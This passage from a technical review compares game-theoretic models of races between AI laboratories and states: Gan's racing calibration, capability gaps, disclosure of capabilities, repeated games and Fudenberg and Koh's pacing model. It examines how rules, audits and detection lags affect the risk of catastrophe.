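Gan's calibration has three laboratories, with r = 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A one-year head start then multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The racing hurdle has three parts:

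| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard that a laboratory does not count | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

A racing laboratory delays another month only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a rule shared by all laboratories.

### Racing compared with a common rule

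Gan reports the following outcomes:

| | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

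The racing hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month with two laboratories to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Four laboratories would use more than 95 per cent of their computing power for research if the model did not require them to reserve 5 per cent for safety.

The common rule almost stops capability research at first, but the takeoff period becomes only about four times as long because computing power keeps growing. Governments and companies may not be willing to wait 69 months. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

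The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

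The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds accepts three times as much hazard as one that counts all of it, for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

All these numbers depend on a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes other inputs, such as the growth of computing power. Gan also chooses κ, the strength of the contest, so that racing laboratories devote 50 per cent of their computing power to research, rather than estimating it from data. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the hurdle that discounting and uncounted hazard cannot explain.

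The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, but the contest's average share over the two orders of removal is 44 per cent, which is less than the uncounted hazard's.

### Where the calibration fails

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on a 50 per cent research share. Discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to push their share above 50 per cent even without a contest.

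Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below this limit. Those surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff, so the risk in the model should be higher than their figures, but they don't show by how much.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Spreading the same danger over fewer months makes each month at a given level of capability more dangerous, so a laboratory avoids more danger by passing through that level quickly. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals use 50 per cent for research would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as it could. If κ instead stays at 0.075, laboratories with a nine- or twelve-month takeoff race at the 95 per cent limit.

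Whether a 50 per cent research share can be an equilibrium also depends on two other assumptions. Gan estimates how quickly safety knowledge accumulates by supposing that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If the pause left that chance above about 49 per cent, a 50 per cent share could not be an equilibrium. It also could not be one if more than about 79 per cent of the danger at full speed comes from having powerful systems in use.

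### What a new rival adds

The models also make different assumptions about what changes when a rival joins:

| Model | Resources when a rival joins | Source of the danger | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax game | Not included | The winner's system | Mutual payment needs a higher risk of disaster |
| Polborn | Not included | The least restricted system | Safer if nobody values winning too highly |
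| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The same pool, split more ways | Too little spending on safety | Faster and more dangerous |
| Gan, main version | Each laboratory keeps its own | An industry total that does not grow with N | Faster and more dangerous |
| Gan, alternative version | Each laboratory keeps its own | A fixed amount per laboratory | More dangerous in total, though each laboratory may slow down |

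A model in which laboratories share a fixed pool of resources reasonably describes a merger or a break-up, where the same chips and researchers change hands. If a new competitor arrives with its own data centres, it is better to hold resources per laboratory fixed. So a finding that break-ups are dangerous does not show that new entrants are dangerous in the same way.

In Gan's main version, a fourth laboratory adds computing power but no hazard, as long as every laboratory keeps the same research share. This isolates the effect on incentives but leaves out the danger from the extra system. In the alternative version, each laboratory adds a third of the original industry hazard, however many laboratories there are. If the prize is worth three times what each laboratory would have without winning, the racing hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and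 7.5 for five. Each laboratory may therefore slow down as a fourth and fifth join. The total probability of catastrophe still rises with the number of laboratories in all the cases Gan calculates, from one to five.

In the tax game, changing which systems can cause a disaster can greatly change the risk without changing developers' incentives. If every careless system can independently cause a disaster, instead of only the winner's, and a developer loses only the prize in a disaster, both thresholds stay the same because the payoffs from paying and skipping remain in the same proportion. But at d = 0.15 and f = 1.5, where everyone skips, the chance of at least one disaster is 28 per cent with two developers and 56 per cent with five.

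### One laboratory's restraint

Laboratories in Gan's model would break an unenforced promise to follow the common rule. At a research share of 0.06 per cent, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 per cent, far below the racing hurdle of 8.3 per cent. Each laboratory would gain by speeding up, even if it knew the others would comply.

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three laboratories slows down anyway and the other two respond:

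| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three follow the same limit | Share of the common limit's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A limit that binds only one of three laboratories achieves a little under a third of what it would achieve if it bound all three. This substantially benefits the rest of the world, but the restrained laboratory gives up much of its chance of winning.

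The rivals do slow down here, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but a different prize could make them speed up instead. When one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as what each laboratory would have without it, and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio in the calibration, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With more laboratories, the prize has to be much larger for the others to slow down too.

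Sharing research would remove the incentive to race, even if no rule limited speed. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would move all of them towards the same danger. Each would then weigh the full hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories would regain some incentive to race if they delayed publication or kept some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

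### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 sets four non-binding requirements for each company: internal controls that monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in the model, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the requirements into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its speed.

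The audits could still make the race safer by leading companies to do more safety work. When every laboratory devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety, the probability falls to 53.6 per cent. It would fall further if laboratories did not respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. If audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. For example, a 25 per cent improvement in productivity would lower the probability from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept the same pace, but they raise their research share to 61 per cent and the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

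These calculations do not predict how much safety work companies would choose to do under the accord. Gan fixes the safety share because serving customers earns laboratories nothing in the model, so if they could choose, they would move the computing power used for customers into safety. The model does not measure how well the audits work either. An audit could also slow development directly if a company had to wait for the results before training or releasing its next system. The accord would have to require this, because a company that waited voluntarily would be in the same position as the single restrained laboratory.

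## Capability gaps and what rivals know of them

The developers in the tax game have been equals so far. Suppose instead that one, the leader, is *a* times as likely to win as the other, the laggard, when both pay the safety cost or both skip it. With *a* = 3, the leader wins three times in four.

### Who breaks the agreement

If both pay, the leader wins with probability a/(a + 1) and the laggard with probability 1/(a + 1). Skipping alone multiplies a developer's odds by f, which raises the leader's chance to af/(af + 1) and the laggard's to f/(a + f). As before, a share d of a careless developer's wins end in disaster. The leader therefore keeps paying if a/(a + 1) is at least af(1 − d)/(af + 1), which rearranges to

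d ≥ (f − 1)/(f(a + 1)).

The same comparison for the laggard gives

d ≥ a(f − 1)/(f(a + 1)),

which is a times as high. With f = 1.5:

| Leader's advantage (a) | Leader keeps paying from d = | Laggard keeps paying from d = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equals) | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 30.3% |

The two thresholds always add up to 1 − 1/f, or 33.3 per cent here, so a capability gap lowers one by as much as it raises the other. An agreement needs both developers, so whether it holds depends on the laggard, who is more tempted to skip safety. With a = 3, being the only one to skip raises the laggard's chance of winning from 25 to 33 per cent, an improvement of a third. It raises the leader's only from 75 to 82 per cent, or about a tenth, though skipping would spoil the same share of either developer's wins.

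At d = 0.18, where equal developers are in an assurance game, a gap of a = 3 gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pays | Laggard skips |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.667, 0.273 |
| Leader skips | 0.671, 0.182 | 0.615, 0.205 |

The leader does best by paying the safety cost whether or not the laggard pays, while the laggard does best by skipping it regardless of what the leader does. With these values of a and f, this is the only equilibrium whenever d is between 11.1 and 25 per cent. This range is the "subversion" region in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, whose formulas give the same thresholds if the winner takes everything and a state loses no more than the prize in a catastrophe.

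Reassuring the laggard would not help here, because it already expects the leader to pay the safety costs. The assurance game disappears once a² exceeds f. With f = 1.5, this happens when a passes 1.22, at which point the leader has only a 55 per cent chance of winning. Building trust can rescue an agreement between close equals, but an agreement between unequal developers requires changing the laggard's payoffs.

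A capability gap can lower or raise the risk of disaster. At d = 0.12, two equally capable developers both skip the safety cost, and the risk is 12 per cent. With a = 3, only the laggard skips it, and the laggard wins a third of the time, so the risk falls to 4 per cent. At d = 0.22, two equally capable developers both pay and there is no risk, but with a = 3 the laggard still skips the cost and the risk rises to 7.3 per cent.

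### Why a wide lead was safe in the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues concluded, more comfortingly, that a leader known to be far enough ahead takes every precaution. The results differ because the two models use different contest functions. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a laggard gains nothing by cutting corners unless it overtakes the leader. In the tax game, a laggard always has some chance of winning.

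Emery-Xu and colleagues use a contest function that covers both possibilities. As in the 2013 model, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. If its performance is ahead of its rival's by k, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk)).

The parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning the race. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the 2013 model.

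In the tax game, doubling decisiveness squares both a and f, because a lead in capability and a saving on safety both count for more. Starting from a = 3 and f = 1.5, with d = 0.18:

| Decisiveness | a | f | Laggard's chance if it alone skips | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 6.0% |
| Doubled | 9 | 2.25 | 20% | 3.6% |
| Quadrupled | 81 | 5.06 | 6% | 1.1% |

As decisiveness rises, the laggard becomes more tempted to skip safety costs, but it also becomes less likely to win, so its carelessness matters less. This holds only if the leader's advantage (a) is larger than what the laggard gains by skipping (f). If the advantage is smaller and only the laggard skips, high decisiveness makes the laggard almost certain to win.

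We can see the same thing when states choose any level of safety. Take an enmity of 1, so that a state's payoff is its chance of winning, q, times its safety, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε costs it εq, and raises its chance of winning by εmq(1 − q), which is worth s times as much. The two balance when

s = 1/(m(1 − q)).

A state therefore takes more care when its rival is less likely to win. Solving this condition for both states at once, with m = 5, gives:

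| Known lead in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster | Risk in the 2013 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 17% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race less dangerous, since neither state can be sure that cutting safety will win it. But luck also lets a laggard that is behind by 1 win about one time in five, and the laggard's low safety accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

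### Laggards that wait and laggards that gamble

In the tax game, a laggard must build now, either carefully or carelessly. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can wait and learn instead. Two states, each at a knowledge level from 1 to 3, decide each period whether to deploy a version of a risky technology. Stafford and colleagues compare a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a tie at level 2.

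In this model, a capability gap is safer than a tie if enmity between the developers is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, because the laggard then waits. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it deploys the best version it has, which makes the gap more dangerous than a tie.

The level-1 version causes a disaster with the lower probability δ₁ when a state at level 2 deploys it, but with probability δ₀ when a state at level 1 does. Let L be the chance that an attempt with this version ends the race, by victory or by disaster. The condition is about the product eL, enmity times L:

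- If eL is at most 2δ₁, neither state deploys anything until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If eL is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If eL is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.

The lower limit comes from comparing waiting with deploying. If two tied states both wait, each is equally likely to master the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. A state that deploys the level-1 version once has a chance L of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but it also runs a risk δ₁ of disaster, which is a loss of 1. Deploying is worthwhile if Le/2 > δ₁.

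A laggard has more to lose by waiting, because the leader will probably win and the laggard then loses the full e. But its own attempt carries the higher risk δ₀, so it gambles only if it strongly dislikes losing and its version works often enough to be worth trying.

In one of the draft's examples, δ₀ is 11 per cent, δ₁ is 1 per cent, a state has a 1 per cent chance of gaining a level each period, and the level-2 version fails harmlessly three times in four. If we set L at 14 per cent, the rules imply these risks in the least dangerous equilibrium:

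| Enmity | What the states do when there is a gap | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait unless the laggard catches up | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | Leader deploys level 1, laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Both deploy level 1 | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8. Each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of disaster and only a 3 per cent chance of victory. It tries anyway because the leader is deploying the safer version every period and will almost certainly win if the laggard waits. If L is 12 per cent instead of 14, the laggard's chance of victory falls to 1 per cent per attempt. It then waits even at an enmity of 0.9, and the risk is just under 8 per cent whether there is a gap or a tie.

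With these numbers, a gap raises the risk far more when the laggard gambles than it lowers the risk when the laggard waits. The reduction is larger when states learn quickly. In the example with 25 per cent chances of gaining a level, an enmity of 0.3 and a δ₀ of 22 per cent, the risk is 3.7 per cent with a gap and 8.7 per cent with a tie.

Stafford and colleagues prove their result for a low δ₁, a middling δ₀ and progress that is either slow or fast enough, and their computations suggest that it holds more widely. The result also extends to three states. A three-way tie is safest when enmity and L are both high, and one leader with two laggards is safest when either is fairly low. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

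Stafford and colleagues warn against taking this result as a reason for other countries to help a frustrated laggard catch up, or to help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, and in their model it never makes a race more dangerous. A laggard that is catching up also passes through the most dangerous stage, when it is capable enough to gamble but still behind.

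### What disclosure does to a race

These states all know exactly how far apart their capabilities are. The 2013 report found that such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues reexamined this in their own model of the race. Two states draw capabilities between 0 and µ. As in the 2013 report, they have either no information about these capabilities, private information or public information.

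Disclosure has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. If two states know that they are exactly equal, the condition for the best level of safety gives

s = 2/(me),

or 1 if that is lower. With an enmity of 0.9, each chooses 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. Lower decisiveness therefore quickly takes the danger out of a close race, which is what makes disclosure dangerous. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these become more careful only slowly as decisiveness falls.

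In their main numerical case, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They conclude that the 2013 warning about disclosure applies only to highly decisive races. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies this to AI. If nobody knows which algorithms will lead to very powerful systems, luck plays a large part and the race is not very decisive. If progress comes mostly from running known algorithms on more computing power, an existing lead matters more.

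They agree with the 2013 report that states are never safer for learning their own capability. If neither state knows any capability, each chooses

s = µ/(2e(F(µ) − F(0))),

or 1 if that is lower. Here F(µ) is the chance that the strongest possible state would beat a random rival that takes equal care, and F(0) is the same chance for the weakest possible state. In their numerical case, the risk of disaster is 1 per cent if m is 5, 11 per cent if m is 10, and 20 per cent in the 2013 limit.

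### A problem with the private-information formula

I doubt the crossover at m = 6 is right. For a state of capability x that knows only its own capability, the published formula sets safety equal to the integral of F(c)^e over c up to x, divided by F(x)^e. This formula calculates the state's chance of winning from raw capabilities, but performance decides the race, and stronger states give up some of their performance for safety, which narrows the gap between rivals.

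The error is visible when µ shrinks to zero. Every state then has the same capability and knows it, so the three information cases should give the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, the no-information formula and the condition for public information both give 2/m. The private-information formula gives about 1.39/m, so it understates how much safety privately informed states would choose.

The error changes the comparison between public and private information. With µ = 1.44, m = 5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 45 per cent under public information. The published formula gives almost the same risk under private information, 44 per cent, but a numerical solution that uses performance throughout gives about 37 per cent. Private information is therefore clearly safer in this case, even though the race is not very decisive.

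The error does not affect the 2013 results, because it disappears when the better performer is certain to win. Public information can therefore still be safer than private information when enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 42 per cent with public information and 56 per cent with private information. The case for disclosure is stronger between rivals with little enmity than between bitter enemies. How much luck changes this will not be known until someone recomputes the private case.

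### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their argument with historical examples. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead and revived a satellite project it had allowed to slip. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the idea that disclosure is dangerous when rivals are close.

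The race for long-range missiles is an example of a wide gap. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded by building faster. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

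Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for the build-up and argue that credible information might have prevented it. True information would probably have calmed the Americans, since they were ahead. But American planners believed they were far behind and raced harder, so the episode does not show that a state gives up when it learns that it is far behind. The Americans seem closer to the capable and hostile laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, although they were wrong about being behind.

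The atomic bomb illustrates a change in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built and of how long it would take. The United States spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer from this that hype can be dangerous, because governments that wrongly believe a technology's progress is fast and certain may take risks that gain them nothing in the actual race.

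### Disclosing capabilities before or during talks

In the tax game, disclosing which developer leads can make an agreement harder to sustain. Suppose that one developer leads by a = 3, with f = 1.5, and both know the size of the gap but not who is ahead. A developer that skips payment while its rival pays has an 82 per cent chance of winning if it is the leader and a 33 per cent chance if it is the laggard, or 58 per cent on average. Mutual payment is then stable if d is at least 0.13. Once both know who leads, d must be at least 0.25.

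| d | Neither knows who leads | Both know who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Both skip, and the risk is 12% | Only the laggard skips, and the risk is 4% |
| 0.20 | Both pay, and the risk is zero | Only the laggard skips, and the risk is 6.7% |

Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium is easier to sustain when developers are uncertain about the gap, and the second row supports this. The first row supports disclosure, because both developers are careless when they don't know the gap, while knowing it at least lets the leader pay safety costs. Negotiators would therefore want to know whether the developers are already holding back. If they are, publishing a ranking could give the laggard a reason to stop holding back.

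During talks, an inspectorate could tell each side whether the other has kept to the agreed limits, while keeping its measurements of capability confidential. But an agreement that depends on developers not knowing their relative positions lasts only until they find out, and they learn a good deal from each other's products. Products do not reveal everything, because AI firms' internal systems can be ahead of the ones they have released, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Their model of firms that pace each other includes a delay before rivals can observe new capabilities.

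If rivals will learn of a wide gap anyway, it is better for the leader to have an offer ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that agreements to share technology or make payments could identify weak laggards and keep them out of the race. In the example at d = 0.18, the laggard gains 0.023 by skipping the safety cost and the leader loses 0.083, so the leader could pay the laggard enough to comply and still be better off. The leader would also have to prove its lead, since a boast like Khrushchev's can provoke the effort it was meant to discourage. Even a proven lead could backfire if the laggard is capable and hostile.

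Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's information as given and leave to future work the study of states that choose what to reveal or spy on each other. This is a serious gap for anyone planning talks, because a developer can be expected to disclose what helps it. A strong developer may reveal its capabilities to discourage rivals, while one close behind may prefer to say nothing, as South Africa did.

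Knowing the size of a lead also helps in deciding how quickly inspectors must catch a breach. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead gives others time to respond, because a follower that breaks the agreement must first catch up. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can at first undermine an early stop, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. The early stop can then be restored only once detection is fast enough.

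## Races over time: when the threat of renewed racing keeps both sides slow

Each developer in the tax game chooses once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. Real developers watch each other and revise their plans. Each can threaten to speed up if the other does, and this threat may keep both slow even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Punishing a cheat in later rounds

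Suppose two developers play the tax game repeatedly, with f = 1.5 and d = 0.05. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, paying the safety cost until its rival skips it and then skipping it in every later round. Each values a payoff one round ahead at δ times the same payoff now. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round.

Developers that keep paying earn R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats earns T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Paying is at least as good if

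δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 0.57, R = 0.50 and P = 0.475, the threshold is 0.07/0.095, or 0.74. It is high because the punishment is mild. A developer that cheats gains 0.07 once and then loses 0.025 a round, so even if it is perfectly patient, the punishment takes about three rounds to cancel the gain. The threshold falls to 0.44 at d = 0.10 and 0.12 at d = 0.15. It reaches zero at d = 0.167, where the single-round game becomes an assurance game.

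This model fits AI poorly because any round could be the last. If one developer wins decisively, its rival has no later round in which to punish it. A disaster would also end the game, but that possibility discourages cheating because a careless developer risks losing all its future payoffs. Taking this into account lowers the threshold at d = 0.05 from 0.74 to about 0.52. Developers that would otherwise put a weight of 0.95 on the next round then keep paying safety costs unless the current round has more than about a 45 per cent chance of settling the race. If they know in advance which round will settle it, they will cheat in that round whatever happened before. Cheating in the round before it therefore can't be deterred by the threat of punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

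The repeated game also starts each round level, whereas a developer that cheats for six months keeps the capability it gained.

### Two firms that can change speed at any time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability A is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions are ready for, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

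There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A system above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up with it.

Before any disaster, a firm earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability, A′ is its rival's, and α > β. A firm's own progress raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them, and equal progress raises profits for both. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

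Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. (Fudenberg and Koh use almost the same example, except that their hazard rises with the distance above the threshold. A constant 0.9 makes racing exactly as valuable as it is in their version.) Both firms start at the threshold. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β, and the hazard works like extra discounting. Per unit of current profit, each firm's payoff is

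1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

If both keep to speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they stay at the threshold and face no risk. Profits grow more slowly, at the rate g(α − β), and the payoff is

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400.

Both firms prefer pacing because racing carries a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time and makes disaster certain eventually.

### When racing and pacing are equilibria

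The outcome depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

| Hazard rate | With these numbers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but never permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the payoffs from racing and pacing. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of both firms' profits but exposes them to the hazard λ. If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more than pacing. A firm that races can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it pace permanently.

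The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. By slowing to g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The term β drops out because the rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not the leader slows. Slowing while the rival races is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in something like an assurance game. The pacing equilibrium relies on firms racing to catch up when they fall behind, so a firm that breaks away and keeps racing gets 0.345 instead of 0.400.

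Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger works too. Both firms pace until either departs from the plan, and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, and it sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the firms don't need to place any minimum weight on the future, because the rival responds at once and a firm that departs never gets a period of racing alone.

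Below the lower cutoff, firms might still cooperate without pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that firms always race there requires r + λ to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). That expression equals 5 in this example, and r + λ is below 3.5, so the proof does not apply. Cooperation may also be dangerous. In the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, two firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing safely.

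### Why slowing alone fails

Suppose one firm starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to g while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff, per unit of its current profit, then depends on what the rival does next:

| Hazard rate | Leader races | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
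| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows alone gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off. Slowing becomes worthwhile if the rival will also slow once it catches up.

If the firms are equally capable, a firm that slows down alone achieves even less. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the rival that keeps racing creates the same danger whether or not the other firm slows down. In Gan's model, by contrast, one laboratory's restraint did reduce the total risk, because every laboratory's system added to it.

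A large lead can also prevent pacing. The formulas imply that the leader slows down only if its lead is no more than about 0.29 at a hazard of 0.9, or about 0.04 at a hazard of 0.6. With a larger lead, it would have to hold back for too long while the rival reduced its profits, so it does better by racing forever.

Firms that are level but already above the threshold may also keep racing rather than pause until safety catches up, because they would earn no growth during the pause and would still face the hazard. At 0.9, they pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold, which means a wait of about 0.12 units of time. If safety is further behind, both race on, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. An agreement could therefore hold if reached early but fail if reached later.

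### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing firms can then grow more quickly and have less to gain from racing. At a constant hazard of 0.9:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | Racing |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing and pacing |
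| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also has an opposing effect. Racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, so racing is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of the lower gain from racing is at least as large as this opposing effect, provided that each extra unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before.

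But faster safety progress may never remove the racing equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium however close g is to 1. Firms may then need to coordinate their pace even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate r does not affect the cutoffs, but it still affects how quickly a firm must catch a cheat.

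### When cheating takes time to see

Fudenberg and Koh allow for the gap between AI firms' internal and released systems by assuming that each model stays hidden for a fixed time L before its firm deploys it. They also assume that only deployed models earn profits and create risk.

Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices when the first faster model comes out, a time L later, and starts to race too. The rival's own faster models take another L to come out, and during that time the cheat builds a lead of (1 − g)L in deployed capability, which it then keeps.

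We can calculate the payoff from cheating, B(L), starting from the moment when the first faster model comes out. At a hazard of 0.9:

1. For a period L, the cheat's deployed capability grows at full speed and its rival's at 0.5. The cheat's profits grow at the rate α − βg = 1.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard of 0.9, their expected value shrinks at the rate 2.4.
2. After that, both deployed capabilities grow at full speed. Profits grow at the rate α − β = 1, and their expected value shrinks at the rate 2.9.
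3. Adding the two periods gives B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9, which simplifies to 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

If detection is immediate, B is 0.345, the ordinary racing payoff. As the lag grows, B rises towards 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it can be sustained as long as B(L) is no higher. B(L) reaches 0.400 when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives L = 0.61.

At this lag, the cheat ends up with a permanent lead of about 0.30. Its profits are then 36 per cent higher than if both firms had started racing together, for as long as no disaster happens. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard:

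| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

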